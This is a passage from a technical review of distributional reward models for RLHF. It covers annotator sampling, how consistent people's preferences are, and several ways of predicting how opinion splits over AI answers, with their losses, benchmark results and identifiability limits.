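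Survey researchers use weights to correct an unbalanced sample. Suppose low-income students are 20% of the college chatbot's users but only 5 of its 100 annotators. Each of the five then gets a weight of 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each of the other 95 gets 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If only the five want to hear about the Pell Grant, the estimated share rises from 5% to the correct 20%. But this estimate rests mostly on five people, and the weighted sample is only about as precise as a random sample of 68. The developer also needs to know annotators' incomes, which is a reason to keep their details, though doing so puts their privacy at risk. Weighting can't correct for differences between low-income students who do paid annotation and those who don't.

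The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to what a distributional model needs. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 2,582 of its prompts have at least ten annotators. With ten annotators, the standard error for an evenly split opinion is still 16 percentage points. The annotators were hired through a data-labeling platform, and only a subset of 2,215 is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. For a separate survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the five countries. Each person judged answers to 20 of 60 prompts, so each prompt had about 5,000 judges and a standard error below one point. But 60 prompts are far too few to train a general reward model.

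The survey also showed that the answers people choose from can be too similar to reveal their preferences. Participants varied widely in whether they preferred answers that expressed traditional or secular values, and security or self-expression, but the 21 language models in the study wrote almost only secular, self-expressive answers in English. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. Asking it to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, and Community Alignment uses this method for most of its opening answers.

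This advice is in tension with Oko and colleagues' finding that a single-score model can go badly wrong when people compare answers that the starting model rarely writes. A developer could include both answers the starting model often writes and answers it rarely writes, and record which is which.

AI models can supply some of the missing judgments, but they need checking against real people. In *PRISM-X*, the language model GPT-4o tried to predict participants' rankings from their profiles and conversations. It almost exactly recovered the four models' overall popularity, but picked an individual's favorite in only 40% of trials. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting a limited number of human labels where simulated labels are likely to be worst, with extra weight on people whom the simulation represents poorly. In tests with synthetic personas,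 true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive quality between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone.

### Are the judgments real preferences?

This effort is wasted if people answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this happens often. They cite survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people answer questions they have never considered, or form a view on the spot based on the question's wording.

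Researchers found 683 cases in PRISM in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated a stock reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers then classified 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and answer were exactly the same. They judged that the participant had no real opinion in 25 cases and formed one on the spot in 14. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the breakdown can't be used to estimate how common either problem is among all ratings.

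Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, which the researchers take as evidence that inconsistency biases the results toward leniency. Another possible explanation is that the filter partly selects strict people and discards a lenient point of view, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

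Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that the main error is discarding valid answers. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. For example, Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963, so either year can be a valid answer to when Malaysia became independent. If people must choose one answer, the data will always contain a winner, even where most people would have accepted several.

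The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted the same share at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The written reasons are more persuasive. For the prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer. Two also accepted an answer about language and identity, because it explained the tension between national language identity and private companies' communication norms.

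*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) offers better evidence against carelessness as the explanation for disagreement. Three annotators had labeled each social media post in a dataset as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that justified their choice. Where two annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive", their marked words overlapped by more than half in 58% of cases, and some had marked exactly the same words. These annotators had evidently read the post and drawn the line between the two labels in different places. The data can't show whether each person would draw it in the same place a week later.

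Both sides could be right about the same person. Someone who finds two answers equally acceptable may not choose the same one each time, which looks like having no opinion. The same person may consistently reject a third answer. General preferences may also be more stable than particular ratings. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that the description they had written two years earlier of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences, although people may be inclined to endorse their own writing.

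Chua and colleagues asked each question only once, so they can't tell whether a person's acceptance of an answer is stable or a passing mood. Researchers building a new dataset could ask people whether each answer is acceptable as well as which is best, and repeat some of the questions after a few days. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated questions would help. A developer could use them to estimate how much of the measured spread comes from individuals changing their answers.

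## Choosing the form of the prediction and training it

A developer who has individual judgments must next decide what the reward model will output. Researchers have tried six forms: a mean and a variance, probabilities for a set of categories, a list of quantiles, samples from a diffusion model, a set of separate reward functions, and a percentage written by a language model. The forms require different data and can represent different patterns of disagreement.

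Suppose annotators rate two answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Half rate the divisive answer 1 and the other half rate it 5, while everyone rates the middling answer 3. Both answers have a mean of 3, so a reward model that predicts average ratings scores them the same. If annotators compare the two directly, half prefer each, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on that comparison also gives them equal scores.

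### A mean and a variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two distributional models in 2023. The simpler one describes each answer's score with a normal distribution, or bell curve, so for every answer *a* it outputs a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a). The predicted outcome of a comparison comes from drawing one score from each answer's curve, independently, and letting the higher draw win. The difference between two normal draws is also normal, so when an annotator prefers *a* to *b* the penalty is

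$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Training needs only ordinary comparisons, and one judge per pair is enough.

Comparing the divisive and middling answers directly gives no information about spread, because their equal means make the predicted win rate Φ(0), or 50%, whatever the standard deviations are. Comparisons with other answers are more useful. For example, an answer that everyone rates 4 always beats the middling answer but beats the divisive one only half the time. With a mean of 3 and the correct standard deviation of 2 for the divisive answer, the model would predict that it beats the answer rated 4 Φ(−0.5), or 31%, of the time. A larger standard deviation brings the prediction closer to the true 50%, so training does assign the divisive answer a wide spread.

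The variances also give a measure of how much the model is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues define

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

which is the share of all variation in scores that the answers themselves account for. For the divisive and middling answers alone it is 0, because their means are equal. Adding one answer that everyone rates 1 and another that everyone rates 5 raises it to two-thirds. In a dataset that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, r² was 0.53, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for the two kinds of judgment separately, although the model never saw which instructions an annotator had followed. On that mixed data, the model also picked the more helpful answer as often as an ordinary reward model did (68.4% against 68.2%).

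Zhang and colleagues had much less success with the same loss. On MultiPref and HelpSteer2 it agreed with annotators' preferences only 53% and 57% of the time, not far above guessing. Their own version changes several things. The first is the assumption of independent draws, which describes similar answers badly. Two paraphrases of the divisive answer would please and annoy the same people, so nearly everyone would call them tied. Independent draws with a standard deviation of 2 would land within half a point of each other only 14% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a correlation ρ:

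$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

They set the correlation ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair tied, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that they tune on separate data. If ρ is 0.9, the two paraphrases' scores are within half a point of each other 42% of the time. They use the correlation only in training, because a new pair has no votes to compute it from.

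The second change is to use ties and strength of preference, which the 2023 loss ignores. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The area under the curve in each band is the predicted share of annotators who choose that label. Training then minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the actual shares p and the predicted shares q:

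$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

This is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

With these bands, the direct comparison between the divisive and middling answers becomes informative, because half the annotators significantly prefer each one. Two answers that everyone found equally good would also split evenly in a forced choice, but here they would produce ties. A normal curve still fits the divided votes badly. With equal means and a standard deviation of 2 for the difference, it gives these shares:

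| Label | Annotators | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly prefer the divisive answer | 50% | 23% |
| Slightly prefer the divisive answer | 0% | 17% |
| Tie | 0% | 20% |
| Slightly prefer the middling answer | 0% | 17% |
| Significantly prefer the middling answer | 50% | 23% |

Training can reduce the penalty by exaggerating the spread. At a standard deviation of 10, each of the outer bands would hold 44% of the probability. The fitted variance would then correctly show that people are divided, but it would overstate the variance of their ratings. Even with the divisive answer's true mean and standard deviation, a normal curve has the wrong shape. It peaks at 3, a rating nobody gave, and if a developer rounds draws from it to the nearest point on the scale, 55% of them come out as 2, 3 or 4.

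Zhang and colleagues' version agreed with 66.4% of preferences on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2 in their tests, about the same as Bradley–Terry models. It was better than the 2023 loss at detecting contested pairs. They changed the correlation, the treatment of ties, the use of strength and the loss at once, so the comparison doesn't show which changes helped.

### Probabilities for categories

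A categorical model gives a separate probability to each of several score levels and can therefore take any shape those levels allow. The second model by Siththaranjan and colleagues uses evenly spaced levels u₁ to uₙ and learns from comparisons. When an annotator prefers *a* to *b*, the penalty is

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(u_i \mid a)\, p(u_j \mid b)\, w_{ij}$$

where w is 1 if the first level is higher, ½ if the levels are equal and 0 otherwise. In words, the sum adds up every combination of levels in which *a* would win.

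With five levels, this model can represent the divisive answer exactly, and it then correctly predicts an even split against answers that everyone rates 2, 3 or 4. But the formula uses only the order of the levels. Replacing the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 would not change any predicted choice, but it would raise the divisive answer's mean from 3 to 50.5. The even spacing is an assumption, and any mean or variance computed from the distribution depends on it. This model also draws the two scores independently, so it has the same problem with paraphrases. It picked the more helpful answer 66.2% of the time, two percentage points less often than the ordinary reward model.

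When annotators rate answers directly, the levels have a fixed meaning. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer2's individual ratings to train a five-way classifier, which predicts the share of annotators who would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5. The loss is again the KL divergence. The target is (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5) for the divisive answer and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) for the middling one, and the classifier can match both. The researchers measure how divisive an answer is by multiplying the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5, which gives 0.25 for the divisive answer and 0 for the middling one.

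The classifier matched 65.9% of preferences, compared with 68.4% for the normal curves. It also cannot use MultiPref, which contains comparisons but no ratings of overall quality for single answers.

### Whether the loss should respect the order of ratings

The KL divergence depends only on how much probability the model gave to the ratings people chose. If an annotator gives a 5, putting the remaining probability on 4 is no better than putting it on 1. The same is true of cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's prediction.

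Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, argue for a loss that takes distance into account. Their model sorts people's reactions into six categories and attaches a reward to each:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Not helpful | −1 | −3 |

In their example, 90% of people find an answer helpful and harmless, and 10% find it neutral and harmless. Two models both get the 90% right but make different mistakes about the remaining 10%. The first predicts that they find the answer unhelpful and harmless. The second predicts that they find it unhelpful and harmful, which is a much worse mistake. Cross-entropy gives both the same penalty.

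The alternative is an optimal transport loss, also known as the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance. It treats the predicted distribution as piles of earth and computes the cheapest way to move them until they match the actual distribution:

$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} T_{ij}\,|r_i - r_j|$$

Here T_ij is the amount of probability moved from category i to category j, r_i is the reward for category i, and the moves must turn the predicted shares into the actual ones. The first model's error is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 and the second's is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35.

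The result depends on the reward table. "Helpful and harmful" and "not helpful and harmless" both have a reward of −1, so moving probability between them adds no penalty, even if the model is confusing a useless answer with a dangerous one.

Li and colleagues had no data from a real crowd, so they had a commercial language model estimate the distributions for 24,000 answers and then play various personas to supply further votes. They trained policy models on the average reward of each predicted distribution. When people chose the best of five models' answers, they picked the model trained with the transport loss 29.7% of the time, against 17.8% for cross-entropy and 17.0% for Bradley–Terry. But a variant with a closely related distance loss got only 21.9%, which suggests details of the implementation matter too. These percentages measure how much people liked the final answers, not how accurately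 the reward model predicted their ratings.

Zhang and Çöltekin (May 2026) compare the losses more directly in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*. They trained the same small network with four different losses to predict how people rate offensive, hateful and toxic texts. The datasets for offensive and hateful texts have three rating levels, with about four and eleven annotators per text respectively. The toxicity dataset has five levels and about five annotators per text.

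Two of the losses were the KL divergence and the earth mover's distance. The third was the earth mover's distance plus a penalty for getting the mean rating wrong. The fourth, cumulative cross-entropy, turns a rating into four yes-or-no questions (is it above 1, above 2, above 3, above 4?) and adds up the cross-entropy for each. The correct prediction is 50% on all four questions for the divisive answer, and 100%, 100%, 0% and 0% for the middling one. This loss takes the order of the ratings into account because a prediction that is further off is wrong on more of the questions.

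The table shows the mean squared error in the predicted variance of each text's ratings and, after the slash, the rank correlation between predicted and actual variance.

| Loss | Offensive | Hateful | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.251 / 0.372 | 0.206 / 0.445 | 1.061 / 0.298 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.227 / 0.393 | 0.216 / 0.454 | 1.179 / 0.307 |
| Earth mover's distance plus mean | 0.206 / 0.386 | 0.197 / 0.445 | 1.087 / 0.303 |
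| Cumulative cross-entropy | 0.248 / 0.371 | 0.204 / 0.449 | 1.056 / 0.306 |

Zhang and Çöltekin conclude that ignoring the distance between ratings hurts performance, particularly on the five-level scale, but the evidence is weak. On the toxicity data, the KL divergence had the lowest correlation, but only by 0.005 to 0.009, and its error was lower than that of either earth mover's loss. A model that predicted the variance directly, without any distribution, had error at least as low as all four losses. Every model underestimated how divided raters were over the most polarized texts. The comparison covers only the variance, so one loss could still be better at recovering the shape of the distribution.

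The earth mover's distance can also train a model toward the wrong prediction when each answer has few ratings. With a single rating, the loss is the average distance between that rating and the predicted ones. For the divisive answer, the correct prediction and the prediction that everyone gives a 3 both have a loss of 2, whether the annotator gives a 1 or a 5. If 60% of people rate an answer 1 and 40% rate it 5, the correct prediction has an average loss of 1.92, while predicting a 1 from everyone has an average loss of only 1.6. The problem fades as the number of ratings per answer grows, and a version that squares the differences between cumulative shares avoids it. This problem may explain why the plain earth mover's distance had the largest variance error on two of the three datasets.

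The KL divergence and cumulative cross-entropy avoid this problem because both are lowest on average at the true shares, even with one rating per answer. For ordered ratings from few annotators, cumulative cross-entropy looks like the safest choice, though its measured gains over the KL divergence are tiny.

### Quantiles

A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies. The 0.5 quantile is the median, for example. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trains a reward model to predict 19 of them, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If the model predicts q for the quantile τ and the actual rating is y, the penalty is

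$$L_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

For the 0.25 quantile, a prediction that is too high is penalized three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, which pushes the prediction down until only a quarter of the ratings lie below it. For the divisive answer, the average penalty is 0.5 if the model predicts 1, 1.0 if it predicts 3 and 1.5 if it predicts 5, so the best prediction is 1. The same is true of all nine quantiles below the median, while the best prediction for the nine above it is 5. The median prediction could be anywhere from 1 to 5, because every value in that range has the same average penalty. For the middling answer, the best prediction is 3 for all 19 quantiles.

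Quantiles can represent two separate groups of opinion without dividing the scale into fixed categories, and the loss accounts for how far each prediction is from the actual rating. One rating per answer is enough if the model can learn from similar answers, but the ratings must be numerical, so comparisons alone aren't enough.

Dorka used eight public datasets with ratings on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and the readability of code. Each quantile of each attribute has its own linear regression, 361 in all. The regressions take their inputs from a language model with 8 billion parameters that stays fixed during training. Dorka leaves it to future work to train on conflicting judgments of the same answer from several people. The learned spread may therefore partly reflect real differences between answers that the language model represents similarly, as well as disagreement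 about a single answer.

To get a single distribution, a second network reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. The model then takes the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles:

$$Q(\tau) = \sum_{m} g_m\, Q_m(\tau)$$

Averaging quantiles across attributes can create disagreement that doesn't exist. Suppose half the annotators rate an answer 5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while the other half do the reverse. With equal weights, each person's overall rating is 3. But each attribute has nine quantiles at 1 and nine at 5, so the averaged quantiles do too. Averaging quantiles is right only if the people who give the lowest ratings on one attribute also give the lowest on the others.

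Dorka's model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8, and the Bradley–Terry model that supplied the fixed inputs scored 83.6. ArmoRM therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement over Bradley–Terry without quantiles. This is not very surprising, since the test uses only each distribution's mean.

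Fitting the quantiles separately can also leave them out of order. A model might put the 0.30 quantile at 3.2 and the 0.35 quantile at 3.0. That would mean 30% of people rate the answer below 3.2 and 35% rate it below 3.0, which is impossible. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) criticize Dorka's method for these crossings and for unstable estimates at the extremes. Sorting the 19 values restores a valid order and never increases their total squared error, but it can't correct them if they are all too high or too low.

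### Samples from a diffusion model

Wang and colleagues also object to normal curves, which have only one peak, and to categories, which are only as fine as their bins. They instead use a diffusion model, a method borrowed from image generators. The model learns to remove random noise from ratings, and it can then create new ratings by starting with pure noise and cleaning it up.

During training, the algorithm takes an actual rating r₀, picks one of 1,000 noise levels at random and computes

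$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where ε is a draw from a standard normal distribution and ᾱ falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. A small network receives the noisy rating, the noise level and a summary of the prompt and answer from a fixed language model. It predicts ε, and the penalty is the squared error. With several attributes, r₀ is a list of ratings, and the penalty skips any attribute that nobody rated.

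The divisive answer shows how this produces two peaks. Let −1 stand for a rating of 1 and +1 for a rating of 5. Given a noisy value r_t, the best guess at the original rating is then

$$\tanh\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; r_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right)$$

When ᾱ is 0.01, the model's guess for a noisy value of 0.5 is 0.05, close to the middle of the scale, because the noise hides which camp the rating came from. When ᾱ is 0.9, its guess for the same value is almost exactly 1. As the noise level falls, the model therefore moves each value toward one end of the scale, and about half of the samples finish near each end.

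To judge a new answer, the trained model works as follows:

1. It draws pure noise as a starting value.
2. The network predicts the noise in that value twice, once with the summary of the answer and once without it.
3. The model combines the two predictions and removes some of the noise.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has taken ten steps, which gives one sampled rating.
5. It starts again from fresh noise until it has 32 samples.

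For each answer, the large language model runs once and the small network runs 640 times. With 32 samples, the share that lands near 5 for the divisive answer still has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The average of the samples serves as an ordinary score, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.5% with one sample to 65.6% with 32.

The third step deserves some caution. Wang and colleagues add to the prediction made without the answer seven times the difference between the two predictions. A multiple of one would sample from the distribution that the network learned. Larger multiples exaggerate whatever sets this answer apart, which in image generation tends to give a better match to the prompt but less variety. A developer who wants accurate shares should not assume that the samples preserve them. (Wang and colleagues did compare their samples with repeated human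 ratings.)

The model samples all 19 attributes together, so in principle it can learn that the people who find an answer helpful are the same people who find it unsafe. Averaged quantiles cannot express this relationship, and the model can learn it only from data in which the same person rated both attributes.

A second version of the model learns from comparisons. Since these contain no ratings, Wang and colleagues assign +0.5 to the preferred answer and −0.5 to the rejected one, and add a Bradley–Terry penalty. These assigned values make the spread hard to interpret. When the divisive and middling answers are compared, each wins half the time, so each gets +0.5 in half the comparisons and −0.5 in the rest. The model would learn the same divided distribution for both from these comparisons, even though everyone agrees about the middling one.

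The version of the diffusion model trained on ratings averaged 66.2 across six scores from five benchmarks. ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues describe as having the same training data and language model, averaged 62.3, and the single-score model that supplied the fixed language model averaged 64.3. The diffusion model is therefore at least competitive at choosing the better answer, but these benchmarks also don't test whether its distributions are right.

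### A set of reward functions

The forms so far attach a distribution to each answer. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead use several ordinary reward functions, each of which gives every answer one score, and attach a weight to each function. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂, the predicted share of people who prefer y₁ is the total weight of the functions that score it higher:

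$$\hat p(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

The set is perfectly pairwise calibrated if this equals the actual share p* for every pair. It is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared error is at most ε:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The average runs over prompts and over pairs of answers that the starting policy model writes.

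In the earlier example, 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A Bradley–Terry model could not fit all three vote shares and predicted the wrong winner between A and B, but two reward functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce every share exactly. For the divisive and middling answers, one function scores the divisive answer higher, the other scores the middling answer higher, and each has a weight of 0.5. Each function also represents one consistent point of view, so one function would give high scores to two paraphrases of the divisive answer and the other would give both low scores.

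One function per annotator would give perfect calibration but would be impractical. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is intractable in general (unless P = NP), even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of every vote share. They also prove that a small set, with size proportional to 1/ε, is enough for approximate calibration. We can see why by picking k annotators at random and copying the preferences of each into a function. By the formula for sampling variance given earlier, the average squared error in the shares is at most 1/(4k), and some choice of k annotators must do at least as well as the average. A typical error of 10 percentage points corresponds to an ε of 0.01, so 25 functions are enough, however large the population is.

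This shows that a good small set exists, but a developer can't build it this way because nobody's complete preferences have been recorded. Halpern and colleagues therefore add reward models one at a time. They train the first on the vote shares with a squared-error loss. To add another, they subtract the set's predictions from the actual shares, train the new model on the difference, and choose new weights for all the models so far. Training time grows in proportion to the number of models.

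They tested this on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with up to eight models per set. On new prompts, two to four models usually had a lower error than any single function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six. The comparison favors the set because it assumes that a single function must predict 0% or 100% for each pair, which is off by 50 points when opinion is evenly split. A Bradley–Terry model doesn't have this limit, since it can predict 50% for such a pair.

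Some functions in a calibrated set might represent extreme views that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree with the population far more often than necessary without losing much calibration. But this guarantee is of little use in a divided population. In the theorem, ensuring that the removed functions hold at most a quarter of the weight means removing only those whose rate of disagreement is more than five times the lowest possible rate, plus a margin. If even the best function disagrees with a random annotator 20% of the time, that threshold is above 100%, so no function can be removed.

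Shares for pairs also do not determine which points of view exist. Every pair of answers splits evenly if half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and half ranks them C, B, A, but also if all six possible rankings are equally common. B is nobody's first choice in the first population and the first choice of a third of people in the second. A calibrated set might contain either mixture, so a developer shouldn't assume that any one function represents a real group, such as the low-income students in the college example. To tell the two populations apart, the developer would need to ask people to rank three or more answers, or to choose their favorite among them.

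### A judge that states the share

Many developers already use a language model to judge answers, and such a judge can state the percentage of people who would prefer each one. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues train judges to do this. The judge reads a prompt with answers A and B, may write out its reasoning, and then gives the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer B.

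They tried two ways of training. With ten votes per pair, the judge learns to write the observed share as text. The loss for this treats the number as a string of characters, so it does not take into account that 0.7 is closer to 0.8 than to 0.1. With one vote per pair, the judge writes a probability p and receives a reward through reinforcement learning:

$$R = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

Here y is 1 if the annotator preferred B and 0 otherwise, and a response without a readable number gets zero reward. Like the squared penalty described earlier, this reward encourages the model to state the true share. Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, which falls to about −6.9 for a confident mistake. It did worse than the squared reward, and they suspect that such large penalties made training unstable.

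The squared reward reduced the mean squared error from 0.107 to 0.076 for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, and from 0.157 to 0.089 for Qwen-2.5-7B, another small model. Temperature scaling takes much less compute. It uses a single fitted factor to make all the untrained model's probabilities for the verdicts "A" and "B" more or less extreme. For Gemma, this came close to the squared reward, with an error of 0.084, which was lower than that of the judge trained on ten-vote shares. It was less effective for Qwen, with an error of 0.117.

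With an error of 0.076, the judge still typically misses the share by about 28 percentage points. Chance variation in the ten votes behind each test share explains at most 0.025 of that error. Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. Before training, Qwen kept the same verdict in only 50–65% of cases when the researchers swapped the answers, depending on how they obtained the verdict. After training, it did so in 90% of cases.

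Besides these votes from AI personas, Li and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three people. The trained Gemma model agreed with the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This shows that the training carries over to human verdicts to some extent, but not that the model's stated percentages match how people's opinions split.

A judge of this kind doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption, and it could predict all three shares correctly for the population that ranks A, B, C or B, C, A. But its predictions can be inconsistent with each other. It might predict that 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 90% prefer C to A. No population could have these preferences, because each person's ranking can satisfy at most two of the three, so the shares can't add up to more than 200%. The judge also predicts 50% both for the divisive answer against the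 middling one and for two answers that everyone finds equally good. Because it compares answers rather than scoring them, a developer who uses it as a reward has to choose which answers to compare each new one with.

### Matching the form to the data and the use

The available judgments rule out some of these forms. If the developer has numerical ratings, categories are the simplest form that can represent the divisive answer correctly. If the developer has only comparisons, the choice depends mainly on whether the goal is to flag contested answers, predict votes or train several policy models.

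| Form | Judgments needed | Prediction for the divisive answer | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Comparisons, preferably with ties and strength | One wide peak at 3 | Flagging contested answers |
| Categories | Ratings, or comparisons if only the order of levels matters | Half at 1, half at 5 | Estimating how many people give each rating |
| Quantiles | Numerical ratings | Nine quantiles at 1, nine at 5 | Finding how low the least satisfied people rate an answer |
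| Diffusion | Numerical ratings, preferably on several attributes | Samples near 1 and near 5 | Fine scales and related attributes |
| Set of reward functions | Vote shares for pairs | High from one function, low from another | Training several policy models with different views |
| Judge that states the share | Votes on pairs | 50% prefer it to the middling answer | Predicting the vote on a given pair |

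## Checking whether the predicted spread is real

A distributional reward model can predict every comparison correctly and still be wrong about the spread of opinion, because very different populations can cast the same votes. More comparisons don't help in such cases. The developer has to ask people other kinds of questions, or check the predictions against several people's judgments of the same answer.

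### What comparisons cannot reveal

Data on what share of people prefer each answer in a pair can't distinguish a population split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A from one in which all six rankings are equally common, because every pair splits evenly in both. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for models in which the answers' utilities are normally distributed and may be correlated. With three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same share for every pair. For example, when all the means are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are.

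They also prove that asking people to choose the best of three answers is enough to recover the means and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and unit. With three answers, these choices and the pairwise shares together show how common each ranking is. For example,

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = P(B \succ C) - P(B \text{ is the best of the three})$$

because anyone who prefers B to C but doesn't put B first must put A first. This gives 50% − 0% = 50% for the divided population, where nobody puts B first, and 50% − 33% = 17% for the one with all six rankings.

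As in the grant example, comparisons also leave mean utility undetermined, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with only two answers. Answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its mean is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, so its mean is −1. Half of each population prefers B, so any method receives the same data from both and must rank the answers the same way. That ranking is wrong for one of the populations. Even a distributional model would predict the same distribution for B in both. Shirali and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the average reward across several types of user.

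A split vote also can't distinguish a divided population from a wavering one. To measure the difference, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, count a vote for one answer as +1 and a vote for the other as −1. A person's leaning is the average vote they would give if someone asked them many times, and persistent disagreement is the variance of these leanings across people. All three populations in this table would vote 80–20 for the college chatbot's answer without the Pell Grant:

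| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier choice | Persistent disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% always choose it, 20% never do | 32% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Everyone chooses it 80% of the time | 32% | 32% | 0 |
| 60% always choose it, 40% see no difference and pick at random | 32% | 20% | 0.24 |

Persistent disagreement is always twice the gap between the two rates:

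$$V = 2\,\big(D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}}\big)$$

A developer can measure how often people change their answers by asking some of them the same question twice. A tie option would identify the 40% in the last row who see no difference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot determine either quantity unless the vote is unanimous. In their simulations, they tested a rule for choosing whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalize the answer or ask a further question. The rule performed near chance with forced choices and became reliable only with both repeated questions and a tie option.

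Repeated judgments are hard to get. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that even a platform with many comparisons may have few repeated ones from any one user. But the formula also holds for averages, so one repeat on each of many pairs is enough to estimate how much of a dataset's disagreement is persistent. The repeat should come some days after the first judgment, because people who remember their earlier choice may repeat it just to be consistent, which would make disagreement look more persistent than it is.

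### Predicted deviations have no fixed unit

A mean-and-variance model faces a further problem even if its bell curves describe people perfectly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two changes to such a model leave every predicted preference as it was. One is to add the same number to all the means, because only differences between means matter. The other is to multiply all the means and all the standard deviations by the same positive number c:

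$$\Phi\left(\frac{c\mu_a - c\mu_b}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma_a^2 + c^2\sigma_b^2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

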